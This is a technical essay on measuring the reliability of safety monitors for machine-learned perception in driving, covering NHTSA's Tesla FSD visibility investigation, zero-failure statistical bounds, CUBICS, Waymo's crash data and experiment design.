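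In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, NHTSA named two versions of the monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asked for the training data and classification threshold of each, so the monitor is probably a learned component too.

### Nine crashes

NHTSA opened its first inquiry, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after four Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). On 18 March 2026 the agency closed that inquiry and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Its summaries of the inquiry and the analysis are both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

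| | PE24031, October 2024 | EA26002, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes counted | 4 | 9, with 6 more incidents under review |
| Deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Suspected defect | FSD does not react appropriately to reduced visibility | The monitor does not detect the problem and warn the driver appropriately |

The last row shows that the inquiry narrowed from FSD as a whole to its monitor. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

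This suggests that the same glare or dust can make both the driving software and the monitor fail, since both depend on the cameras. Noise similarly made both the runway network and its box monitor fail. Glare would not impair a radar as it does the cameras, though radar has other limits.

Tesla has changed the monitor since the fatal crash on 28 November 2023. It reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update the next day. The dates suggest that the crash or the report prompted the work, but NHTSA does not say so. In March 2026 the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

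Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. This is a weak claim, because an earlier alert might still have come too late to prevent a crash. The analysis also implies that the update probably would not have changed the other six. NHTSA's concern covers both the original monitor and the updated version.

### Crashes that may be missing from the count

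The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period.

To count a crash of this kind, someone has to establish that FSD was on and that visibility was poor. If the monitor fails to detect glare, the car's log may contain no sign of it, and a search of the logs for visibility alerts would then miss the crashes that matter most.

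NHTSA changed its definition of a relevant crash between 2024 and 2026. Its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) included crashes where the car had detected poor visibility or a consumer had alleged it. The 2026 letter added crashes where a later assessment identified poor visibility. It also required FSD to have been engaged within the last 15 seconds before the crash, rather than the last 30, so counts under the two definitions are not directly comparable.

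The other sources also provide little evidence. NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes from media reports or from crash reports that manufacturers must file under a federal order, and of the other two from Tesla during the inquiry. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no owner complaints. Outsiders cannot easily learn more because federal crash records are partly redacted, a problem that Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise in connection with other recent deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

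### The questions of July 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests. Several correspond closely to the quantities that researchers measure in experiments:

- **Timing.** For each kind of poor visibility that makes FSD hand over to the driver, NHTSA wanted the time from when the obstruction comes into view to when the monitor recognises it, and from there to the alert. It also wanted the time from the alert to the handover.
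- **Accuracy.** Tesla had to give counts of true and false positives and negatives for both versions of the monitor, and the number of training and test examples showing fog, glare or dust.
- **False alarms.** NHTSA asked about every update since April 2023 that reduced needless detections or braking in poor visibility, and whether these updates changed the rate of missed detections.
- **The alert itself.** A 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wanted the reasons and any tests of how the change affected drivers.

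No score for the detector would show whether drivers notice its alerts. If drivers overlook a silent yellow alert, the monitor protects them less, even if it detects glare as well as before. A quieter alert might also be sensible if drivers had learned to ignore the loud one after too many false alarms. Deciding between these possibilities requires evidence about drivers, and none is public.

NHTSA also asked for all the material underlying an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public, and the title alone is weak evidence.

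Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). These included the crash details, the list of driver alerts and the updates on false alarms.

The case appears to be still open in early December 2026, with no recall or closure announced and no public version of the answers. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an engineering analysis is normally the last step before NHTSA closes a case or pushes for a recall, and the agency usually completes one within 18 months, which would be September 2027. Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall* covers a separate case that NHTSA closed on 4 December 2026, when it rejected a petition about unintended acceleration and attributed the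 incidents to driver error.

### Tesla's position

Tesla's main answer to criticism of FSD is that the driver remains responsible. FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech*, which concerns a separate inquiry, reports that Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the car cannot drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene. In a 2025 email to Tesla, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, noted that the company's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times.

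A driver who is watching the road can see fog or a low sun without an alert, but cannot tell how well the cameras are working in those conditions. FSD may also have handled similar glare well many times before. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they had to intervene.

Tesla's publicity also weakens the argument. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. They include a Tesla post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's claim that it "can operate in all conditions". A safety case that relies on an alert driver would have to account for how such messages affect how closely people watch the road.

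Tesla's other answer is a technical change, a "direct photon-counting" capability that it announced on an earnings call in April 2025. According to NHTSA, Tesla claims this eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. If it works, the monitor will have less to detect in glare. Fog and dust are a different problem because they block or scatter light before it reaches the camera. The change could also alter the images that the monitor checks, and NHTSA asked whether Tesla had adjusted the monitor's thresholds as a result. Tesla gave the agency a presentation on the method but requested confidentiality for it in *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025).

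### Failures without a rate

The nine crashes are good evidence that the monitor does not reliably warn drivers in time when common conditions impair the cameras. A single well-documented failure would show that it does not always do so, and several failures in ordinary glare, fog and dust are unlikely to be freak events. The crashes also show that Tesla's work before release, whatever it consisted of, did not prevent these failures.

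It is still unknown why the monitor missed glare and dust. Tesla may have had too few examples of these conditions, or it may have known about the missed detections and accepted them to avoid false alarms. Tesla's test images may also have differed from what the cars later encountered, so that the monitor did well in testing but not on the road. The accuracy figures that NHTSA requested could help distinguish between these explanations.

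The crashes do not show how often the monitor fails, because NHTSA's investigators started from crashes, and a timely warning tends to prevent one. If a timely warning always prevented a crash, they would have found a missing or late warning in every crash, whether the monitor worked in 99% of encounters with glare or in 1%.

The following table sets out what a full count would contain.

| What happened with FSD engaged | Publicly known number |
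|---|---|
| Poor visibility, missing or late warning, crash | Up to 9 counted, possibly more |
| Poor visibility, missing or late warning, no crash | Unknown |
| Poor visibility, timely warning | Unknown |
| Good visibility, false warning | Unknown |

The share of encounters in which the monitor fails is the sum of the first two rows divided by the sum of the first three. This share depends heavily on the unknown numbers. For example, if one missing or late warning in a thousand led to a crash, nine crashes would imply about 9,000 such failures. The monitor would then have failed in 9% of encounters if FSD had met poor visibility 100,000 times, or 0.09% if it had done so 10 million times. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and no public evidence favours either number of encounters.

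The 3.2 million vehicles cannot serve as the denominator because NHTSA lists them as equipped with FSD, which does not show how many use it or how often they drive into fog. Musk said in December 2026 that FSD had 1.7 million paying customers, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). That figure counts people worldwide and does not measure how often they drive in poor visibility.

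Tesla also reports millions of miles driven with FSD between major crashes. BGR's *Tesla's FSD Feature May Be Popular With Seniors* notes criticism of the method. Even if the method were perfect, an average over all driving could mask a high risk in glare, just as a detector's overall test accuracy can mask its errors at dusk.

### Data that would give a rate

Someone with access to Tesla's records could calculate a failure rate from the following:

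- the distance driven and the number of encounters with poor visibility while FSD was engaged, separated by cause and severity
- every visibility alert, with its timing and whether visibility was in fact poor
- encounters with poor visibility that brought no timely alert, including those that ended harmlessly
- what drivers did after each alert, and how long they took
- all crashes with FSD engaged, identified by one rule throughout, with the software version and the type of alert in use

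The count of glare encounters must come from something other than the monitor. Suppose that cars meet glare 1,000 times and the monitor detects it 600 times. If Tesla counted glare only when the monitor detected it, the records would show 600 encounters and 600 detections, a detection rate of 100% instead of 60%. Reviewers could instead label a random sample of video, or Tesla could combine the cars' positions with weather records and the angle of the sun.

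To find out whether the monitor reduces harm, analysts would also need a comparison, such as similar cars in similar fog with and without the update. Differences between drivers, roads and software versions could distort that comparison, and because crashes are rare, it would need data from a great deal of driving.

Full answers to NHTSA's July letter would supply only part of this information. The agency asked for mileage by driving mode for each month since July 2024, but not for mileage in poor visibility. It asked how many visibility alerts occurred during drives that ended in a crash, but did not specifically ask for the number on all other drives. NHTSA could still receive those figures if Tesla has studied them, because it also requested all of Tesla's tests and analyses relating to the suspected defect.

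## Data from vehicles in service: what it can add after release

Field records of the kind missing from the Tesla case can give a failure rate. A long enough record with no failures can also support a safety claim, but the distance needed to support a claim about serious harm is too long for anyone to drive before release.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, where a trial may be a mile, an hour or an encounter with a pedestrian. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When this is below 5%, a system with a failure rate of p or worse would rarely have produced such a clean record, so engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

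n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. SMIRK's 50 successful simulated drives left room for a failure rate of up to 6% for this reason, since 3/50 is 0.06.

To show that a system fails less than once in ten million hours, engineers need about 30 million hours without a failure. A hundred cars running day and night would take 34 years to log that many. If one failure occurs, engineers need about 47 million hours in total.

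In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving continuously at an average of 25 miles per hour. If their true death rate were 20% below the human rate, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles.

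Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a test of the injury rate needs only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury. Limits on a single component can be even easier to test. For example, showing that a component misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters requires 30,000 encounters without a miss, which a developer could collect. Testing before release can therefore settle claims about frequent errors, but someone still has to show how those errors relate to rare deaths.

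### What an update or a new city does to the count

The calculation assumes independent trials, unchanged software and unchanged conditions. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, who describes RAND's argument as "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". Developers of driverless cars regularly break this assumption.

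Suppose a fleet drives 300 million miles without a death, but its developer replaces the software nine times during that period. If each of the ten versions drove 30 million miles, the latest version's record supports an upper limit of one death per 10 million miles, ten times weaker than the limit from all 300 million miles. The older miles are also relevant evidence if the versions are similar, but the developer has to justify how much weight to give them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) proposes doing this with conservative Bayesian inference, which calculates the lowest confidence compatible with what the assessor is willing to assume. The assessor states partial knowledge of how the failure rates before and after the change are related, and the method uses only as much of the old evidence as that knowledge justifies. The same calculation works when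 an existing version is used in a new city.

The same applies to driving conditions. If 1% of those 300 million miles were in heavy rain, those 3 million miles would support a limit no lower than one death per million miles in heavy rain. A developer moving from Phoenix to a wetter city would have to rely on that weaker limit.

Trials are not independent when one cause affects many of them. A hundred cars that pass through the same fog bank provide less evidence than a hundred cars that each pass through a different one. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when a cautious assessor has some doubt about independence, further failure-free tests can eventually reduce the confidence they may claim. This is probably because a very long run without failures is as consistent with correlated tests as with reliable software. The effect disappears if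 the assessor allows that the software may be completely free of faults, which is easier to believe of a simple reactor protection system than of a pedestrian detector.

### CUBICS: a separate estimate for each situation

To account for changing conditions, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as clear daytime or rain at night. Each component has a contract. Its assumptions give the probability of each situation, and its guarantees give the probability that the component works correctly in that situation. Engineers update both from field data.

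The contracts use subjective logic, a form of probability that also records how much evidence lies behind a number. An opinion about a claim, for example that the detector will find a pedestrian, divides a total of 1 into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. After r successes and s failures,

b = r / (r + s + 2)

d = s / (r + s + 2)

u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The expected probability of success is E = b + a × u, where a is the base rate, the probability engineers would assume with no data. Without data, u is 1 and E equals a. As data accumulate, u shrinks and E approaches the observed success rate.

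The following invented example has two situations and a base rate of 0.5.

| Situation | Pedestrians found | Missed | b | d | u | Expected miss rate (1 − E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 9,989 | 9 | 0.9989 | 0.0009 | 0.0002 | 0.1% |
| Rainy night | 489 | 9 | 0.978 | 0.018 | 0.004 | 2.0% |

A detector's overall miss rate is the average of its miss rates in different situations, weighted by how often each situation occurs. Suppose the miss rate is 2.0% on rainy nights and 0.1% otherwise. If 5% of encounters happen on rainy nights, the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2.0% = 0.195%. If that share rises to 30% in winter, the overall rate becomes 0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 2.0% = 0.67%. The rate has more than tripled, although the detector and the evidence about it are the same. Engineers can make this correction from weather and time of day alone, without knowing whether any particular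 detection was right, so the data it requires are among the easiest useful data to collect on the road.

A car's system may not identify the situation with certainty. If it assigns 80% to clear weather and 20% to rain when the detector misses someone, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the clear-weather count and 0.2 to the rain count. The method also calculates how often a combination of conditions occurs by multiplying their individual shares, which works only if the conditions are independent. Suppose fog is present for 2% of driving, and dawn and dusk make up 10%. Multiplying gives 0.2% for fog at dawn or dusk, but if half of all foggy driving occurs at those times, the true share is 1%.

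### How CUBICS performed

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 trials in eight situations with known failure rates. The estimates approached the true rates but remained more uncertain for the rarer situations. This confirms that the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold, which the simulation ensured by keeping each failure rate constant and always giving the program the correct situation.

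They then tested a YOLOv12 object detector on 10,000 labelled images from BDD100K, the driving dataset on which the street-scene networks failed. The table shows the detector's recall for people.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
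| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The strongest argument for the method is that the pooled figure does not show the low recall in fog. But the fog estimate comes from only 22 people. If they were independent cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. People in the same picture are not independent, so the range is probably wider. Herd and colleagues reasonably recommend either keeping the car out of such conditions or collecting more data in them.

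Combining the situations gave the same overall recall as pooling, but with 21 times the uncertainty. By the formula for u, that is as much uncertainty as there would be with data on about 1,150 people instead of the actual 24,650. The uncertainty is larger because it accounts for situations that are scarce in the data and for doubt about how often each situation occurs.

The method is less reliable when the car misjudges the weather. Herd and colleagues tested this by moving evidence from clear days into other situations, and concluded that realistic errors did not change which situations looked riskiest. But by their formulas, if 1% of the clear-day cases were wrongly filed under fog at dawn or dusk, the expected recall there would rise from 25% to 51%, and its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030. At 5%, fog at dawn or dusk would look safer than a rainy night. The paper describes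 uncertainty as rising with such errors, but under its own formula added evidence can only lower it. Misfiled cases most easily distort the estimates for rare, dangerous situations because those situations contain few real cases.

CUBICS also never discounts old evidence, so results from an earlier software version would still count at full weight unless engineers reset the contract. The number of situations also grows quickly. BSI's stop-sign example had 1,728 combinations of conditions, and showing a failure rate below 0.1% in every one would take more than five million failure-free trials. Conditions that nobody listed have no contract. The method is meant for vehicles in service, but this evaluation used an existing dataset in which people had already labelled every pedestrian.

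### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

The largest public record of driverless cars comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. On 24 September, Waymo (2026) announced its latest comparison with human drivers. It covers 271.3 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

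| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of fault. The human rates come from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the same counties, excluding freeways. Analysts weight those rates towards the areas where Waymo drives most. They raise the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police, but make no such correction for the other two outcomes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to an earlier 56.7 million miles.

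The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities has much snow. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Automatic braking is unlikely to explain most of the difference. According to Waymo, it prevents about half of the crashes in which a car hits the one ahead, and those are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would reduce the total by roughly an eighth. The human benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to erase the difference in injury crashes.

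The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently reached a similar conclusion in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which compared about 50 million driverless miles through 2024 with human driving in the same places. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The reduction ranged from 35% in San Francisco to 76% in Phoenix, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's cars had 4% more crashes. The average across cities is therefore a poor predictor of the difference in a new city.

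Waymo's total nearly equals the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but it is still too small for a reliable comparison of death rates. At the 2013 US rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. The total also combines many versions of the software, because dividing it would leave too few crashes per version. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, and later uses the crash record to check whether that process works.

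### Why a fleet record cannot credit a component

Waymo's low crash rate is strong evidence about the whole service, which includes the choice of roads, several kinds of sensors, the driving software and staff who can advise a car remotely. Other combinations of good and bad parts could have produced the same rate.

A developer who copies a monitor from another car may learn nothing about its value from that car's crash record. Suppose the car's detector misses 1% of pedestrians and the monitor catches 90% of those misses, while a second car has no monitor but its detector misses only 0.1%. Both cars fail to notice one pedestrian in a thousand, so their crash records would look alike. A monitor could also get worse for months without causing more crashes if another safeguard made up for it.

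Engineers can count how often a safeguard fails when it is needed. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) does this for an aircraft that uses learned perception while taxiing. A safety barrier disengages the perception if the aircraft strays too far from its intended position. In one example, at least eight successful disengagements in ten would confirm the performance assumed in the design. Ten cases are very few, so eight successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 49%. More usefully, the paper recommends keeping the original measure even if the barrier is later relaxed in operation to act only after a larger deviation. Late disengagements then still count as failures, and the gradual loosening stays visible.

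### Errors that leave no record

To count a component's failures, engineers must know what its output should have been. This is seldom known on the road, but they can sometimes work it out later. If a detector first finds a pedestrian at 30 metres, they can trace the person back through the video and see that it should have found them at 80. But if the detector never finds the person and no incident follows, the log looks the same as one from an empty street. The investigation into Tesla raised the same concern about glare that a monitor fails to detect.

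Reviewers can look for silent errors by labelling a random sample of recordings, but the zero-failure rule also applies to this sample. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters, reviewers must check about 300,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

If a monitor responds to an alarm by braking and nobody is hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that engineers then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. The engineers need the car's speed, the positions of other road users and the planned path from before the alarm, and the result depends on how they model other people's reactions.

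The amount of detail in the log also limits what assessors can conclude. In Salako and Muhammad's illustration, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions in one type of traffic, with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarser log might record only that there were four errors, which could be anything from four false alarms to four missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors who try to make pessimistic assumptions about the missing detail can still make dangerously optimistic claims. Developers therefore need to decide what to record before the cars go into service.

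The most serious limit of field data is that people may be hurt while it accumulates. Field data can reveal a fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers, but part of the evidence is the deaths the fleet causes. Such a fleet would cause its first death after about 9 million miles on average. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would be expected to cause three deaths over RAND's 275 million miles.

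### Shadow operation and staged release

Developers can reduce this cost by running a new component in shadow mode, where it processes real sensor data but has no control over the car. Herd and colleagues call its outputs "safe probes". Shadow mode suits monitors particularly well because their alarms don't affect the drive, so engineers can see what happened next and judge whether the car needed to stop. If the driver or another system brakes, engineers still have to work out what would have happened otherwise. A few months of this on many cars would give a good estimate of false alarms per hour, which simulators and image datasets cannot provide.

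Shadow mode, in which a new detector runs without controlling the car, reveals only some missed dangers. Developers can compare the new detector with the one in control and label the cases where they disagree, but errors that both make remain hidden. Shadow mode also cannot show how other drivers would react if the car braked in response to the new detector's alarms.

Staged release adds the missing reactions gradually. A developer may begin with trained operators behind the wheel, continue with a few driverless cars in one area, and expand only if the results are good. Waymo followed this pattern, opening a public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million earlier miles with trained operators. That was enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions, but not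 in severe ones.

Engineers can base the size of each stage on the evidence so far. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, in which each safe period supports a prediction about a limited period ahead. In a simple version, engineers begin by treating every failure rate as equally likely. After n failure-free miles, the probability of m more is then (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). After a million failure-free miles, this gives 91% for the next 100,000 miles but only 9% for the next ten million. Expanding in small steps therefore keeps the predicted risk of each step low. The published method makes more cautious starting assumptions than this example.

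Small stages can miss rare hazards. A hazard that causes one crash per 100 million miles has about a 1% chance of causing a crash in a million-mile pilot, so it will probably show up only after the fleet has grown. Developers also have to decide how many stages to repeat after each software update, because repeating all of them would make frequent updates impractical.

Delaying release can also do harm, because human drivers continue to kill people in the meantime. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, point out that earlier work by Kalra assumed that developers know exactly how safe their cars are at release. They propose releasing a car when its expected safety is acceptable, even though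 the true risk may turn out to be higher, provided that feedback from the road will reliably and quickly reduce the uncertainty. This is a reasonable basis for a staged release if the developer has decided in advance which results would stop the expansion and records enough data to detect them.

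## An experiment that would measure what a monitor adds

A controlled experiment could measure how much of a car's safety comes from its monitor, which a fleet's crash record cannot show because it reflects the whole vehicle. Engineers would run the same car through the same situations with the monitor, without it, and with a substitute that intervenes just as often but at random. They would compare the hazardous events and the lost service in the three versions.

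Published driving experiments each omit part of this design. Xiong and colleagues, for example, ran the same planner with and without alarm-triggered braking, but they did not test braking triggered at random, and their monitor predicts collisions instead of flagging unusual inputs.

### Three versions of one system

Before the first run, the engineers would fix the following in writing:

- the safety requirement, including which events count as hazardous
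- the operational design domain (ODD), and how often each condition occurs in it
- the network, the monitor and the monitor's threshold
- the rule for confirming an alarm, and the fallback that follows
- the number of runs, and the result that would count as success

This stops a team from trying ten thresholds and reporting the one that happened to do best. The list includes the fallback because the same alarm can help when it triggers one fallback and do harm when it triggers another.

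Each scene then runs three times from the same starting state. Comparing the runs scene by scene reveals harm that the total number of collisions would hide. If the monitor prevents 40 collisions in 1,000 scenes but causes 10 new ones by braking, the total falls by 30. The scene-by-scene comparison also identifies the 10 new collisions, which engineers may be able to prevent with a better fallback.

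The random version has to match the number and length of the real monitor's interventions. If it flagged 1% of frames independently, it would hardly ever flag three in a row, so a car that waits for three flagged frames in a row before braking would hardly ever brake. One way to match them is to take the times at which the real monitor intervened in one drive and apply them to a different drive.

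The closest existing experiment is *RESCUE*, which used simulated robot arms. The researchers saved the state of the robot and its software at many points in each task, then restarted from those points, either letting the robot continue or making it perform a scripted recovery. They did this 128,340 times. They also calculated the loss from stopping and restarting the task. They replayed 3,000 saved states, and every replay reproduced the original motion exactly.

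In 5 of 15 comparisons, the researchers established that using an alarm to stop and restart the task cost less than random alarms. In none of the 15 did they establish that it cost less than leaving the robot alone. A monitor whose scores the researchers had deliberately reversed also did better than random alarms, in all four of its tests. Beating the random version is therefore too weak a test by itself, and the experiment needs the version without a monitor as well. Acting on alarms can still pay when failures are common. Under weakened conditions, in which the robot failed more often, one monitor had a lower cost than leaving the robot alone in three of six tests. (Every failure in *RESCUE* was a robot running out of time, so an early stop could save time but could not prevent an injury.)

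### The hazard that remains

Let h be the rate of hazardous component errors, meaning errors that would lead to harm if nothing intervened. Let d be the share of them that the monitor detects in time, and q the share of detected errors that the fallback fails to handle. The residual hazard rate is

r = h[(1 − d) + dq]

The first term in the bracket covers errors that the monitor misses, and the second covers errors that it detects but the car still fails to handle safely.

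If a pedestrian detector makes one hazardous error in 10,000 hours and the safety requirement allows one in 1,000,000, the bracketed term can be at most 0.01.

| Errors detected (d) | Fallback failures (q) | Bracket | One hazardous event per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0.40 | 25,000 hours |
| 90% | 0% | 0.10 | 100,000 hours |
| 99% | 0% | 0.01 | 1,000,000 hours |
| 99% | 10% | 0.109 | 92,000 hours |
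| 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.00998 | 1,003,000 hours |

In the fourth row, a monitor that detects 99% of hazardous errors misses the target by a factor of 11 because the fallback fails one time in ten. Such a failure rate is possible. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) simulated cars that lost the connection to their remote driver and braked to a standstill in front of a human driver. Up to 86% of the selected scenes ended in a rear-end collision when the driver behind took 2.5 seconds to react, and about 10% did under another set of assumptions. The researchers selected the scenes, so these are not rates for ordinary traffic, but they show that engineers cannot assume that q is zero.

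A fallback can also come too late. In 32 of 66 failed attempts in one of the main *RESCUE* conditions, neither continuing nor using the scripted recovery from any saved point met the researchers' standard for likely success. Even a perfect detector could not have rescued those attempts with the responses available.

The formula leaves out the harm from false alarms. If the car makes g needless interventions an hour and each has a probability c of causing harm, they add g × c to the hazard rate. One needless stop per 100 hours, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash each time, adds one event per 100,000 hours. Adding the residual rate of one per 1,000,000 hours brings the total to about one event per 91,000 hours. The car is about nine times safer than without the monitor, but its hazard rate is still 11 times the required limit. An experiment should therefore report both whether the monitor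 helps and whether the whole system is safe enough.

### Counting events instead of frames

Even with a perfect fallback, the car in the example needs a monitor that detects at least 99% of hazardous errors. By the zero-failure bound, showing this with 95% confidence requires the monitor to detect all of 299 independent hazardous errors, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If the monitor misses one, the test needs 473 errors in total.

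Because the fallback must also work, engineers need even more tests if they test the two parts separately. To show that the monitor misses at most 0.5% of errors and the fallback fails on at most 0.5%, they need 598 successes for each, with no failures. Testing the monitor and fallback together is more efficient, since 299 hazardous errors without harm would support the 0.01 limit directly. Separate tests are still useful for finding out which part to improve.

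At one hazardous error per 10,000 hours of driving, collecting 299 errors on the road would take about three million hours, or 3.4 years for a hundred cars driving day and night. Simulation can produce errors much faster, but they must resemble real ones and occur in realistic proportions. If 80% of hazardous errors come from glare and 20% from unfamiliar objects, a monitor that detects 99.9% of the first kind and 90% of the second detects only 97.9% overall. A test with too large a share of glare errors could overstate that overall rate.

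The 299 errors also have to be separate events. If the network misses one pedestrian for three seconds and the camera takes 10 images a second, that produces 30 errors. The images show the same person in the same light, so a monitor that flags the first error will probably flag most of the others. Ten such pedestrians would produce 300 errors, but a monitor that flagged them all would have only ten independent successes, enough to support a detection rate of at least 74%.

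The same mistake can make a detector look far safer than it is. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) analyzed the example of a car approaching a stopped car. The tracking software loses the stopped car after nine missed frames in a row, and five more lead to a crash. They estimated that at most about 23% of frames have a hazardous miss. If misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be 0.23¹⁴, or roughly one in a billion. If the detector usually keeps missing an object it missed at first, the probability could be close to 23%. Salvi and colleagues didn't assume independence. They treated every missed frame as a crash, which is safe but very pessimistic.

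Salvi and colleagues' test of monitors also shows how rare hazardous errors can be. By their figures, only about 13 of more than 2,000 images contained a hazardous miss. A neural-network monitor caught about 11 of these but rejected more than three quarters of all the images. Rejecting images at random at the same rate would catch about 10. Their own monitor rejected few images and caught none of the 13. They attribute its low safety gain to the limited room for improvement inside an already restricted operational design domain. Thirteen events are too few to establish a detection rate near 99%.

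Repeated simulations have a similar problem. Xiong and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, 50 for each of 20 combinations of scene and scenario. Runs of the same combination share a street and a type of encounter, so the 1,000 runs contain less information than 1,000 different scenes would. *RESCUE* measured the effect of such grouping on its 481 task variants, which came from ten basic tasks. When the researchers accounted for the grouping, the 95% interval for the extra restarts per completed task with one monitor widened from 0.03–0.14 to 0.02–0.28.

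### What confirmation buys and costs

A car that processes 10 frames a second processes 36,000 an hour, so a 1% false-alarm rate gives 360 flagged frames an hour. That is far too many if the car brakes at each one. Braking only after several flagged frames in a row can help, but it helps less when false alarms come in bursts than when they are scattered.

The next table compares independent false alarms with false alarms that come in bursts of 30 frames, such as those caused by three seconds of low sun. Both patterns produce 360 flagged frames an hour.

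| Flagged frames required in a row | False interventions per hour, independent frames | False interventions per hour, bursts of 30 | Added delay | Distance travelled at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 360 | 12 | 0 s | 0 m |
| 2 | About 3.6 | 12 | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| 3 | About 0.04 | 12 | 0.2 s | 4 m |
| 10 | Practically none | 12 | 0.9 s | 18 m |

With independent frames, waiting for three almost solves the problem. With bursts, waiting for ten doesn't remove a single false intervention.

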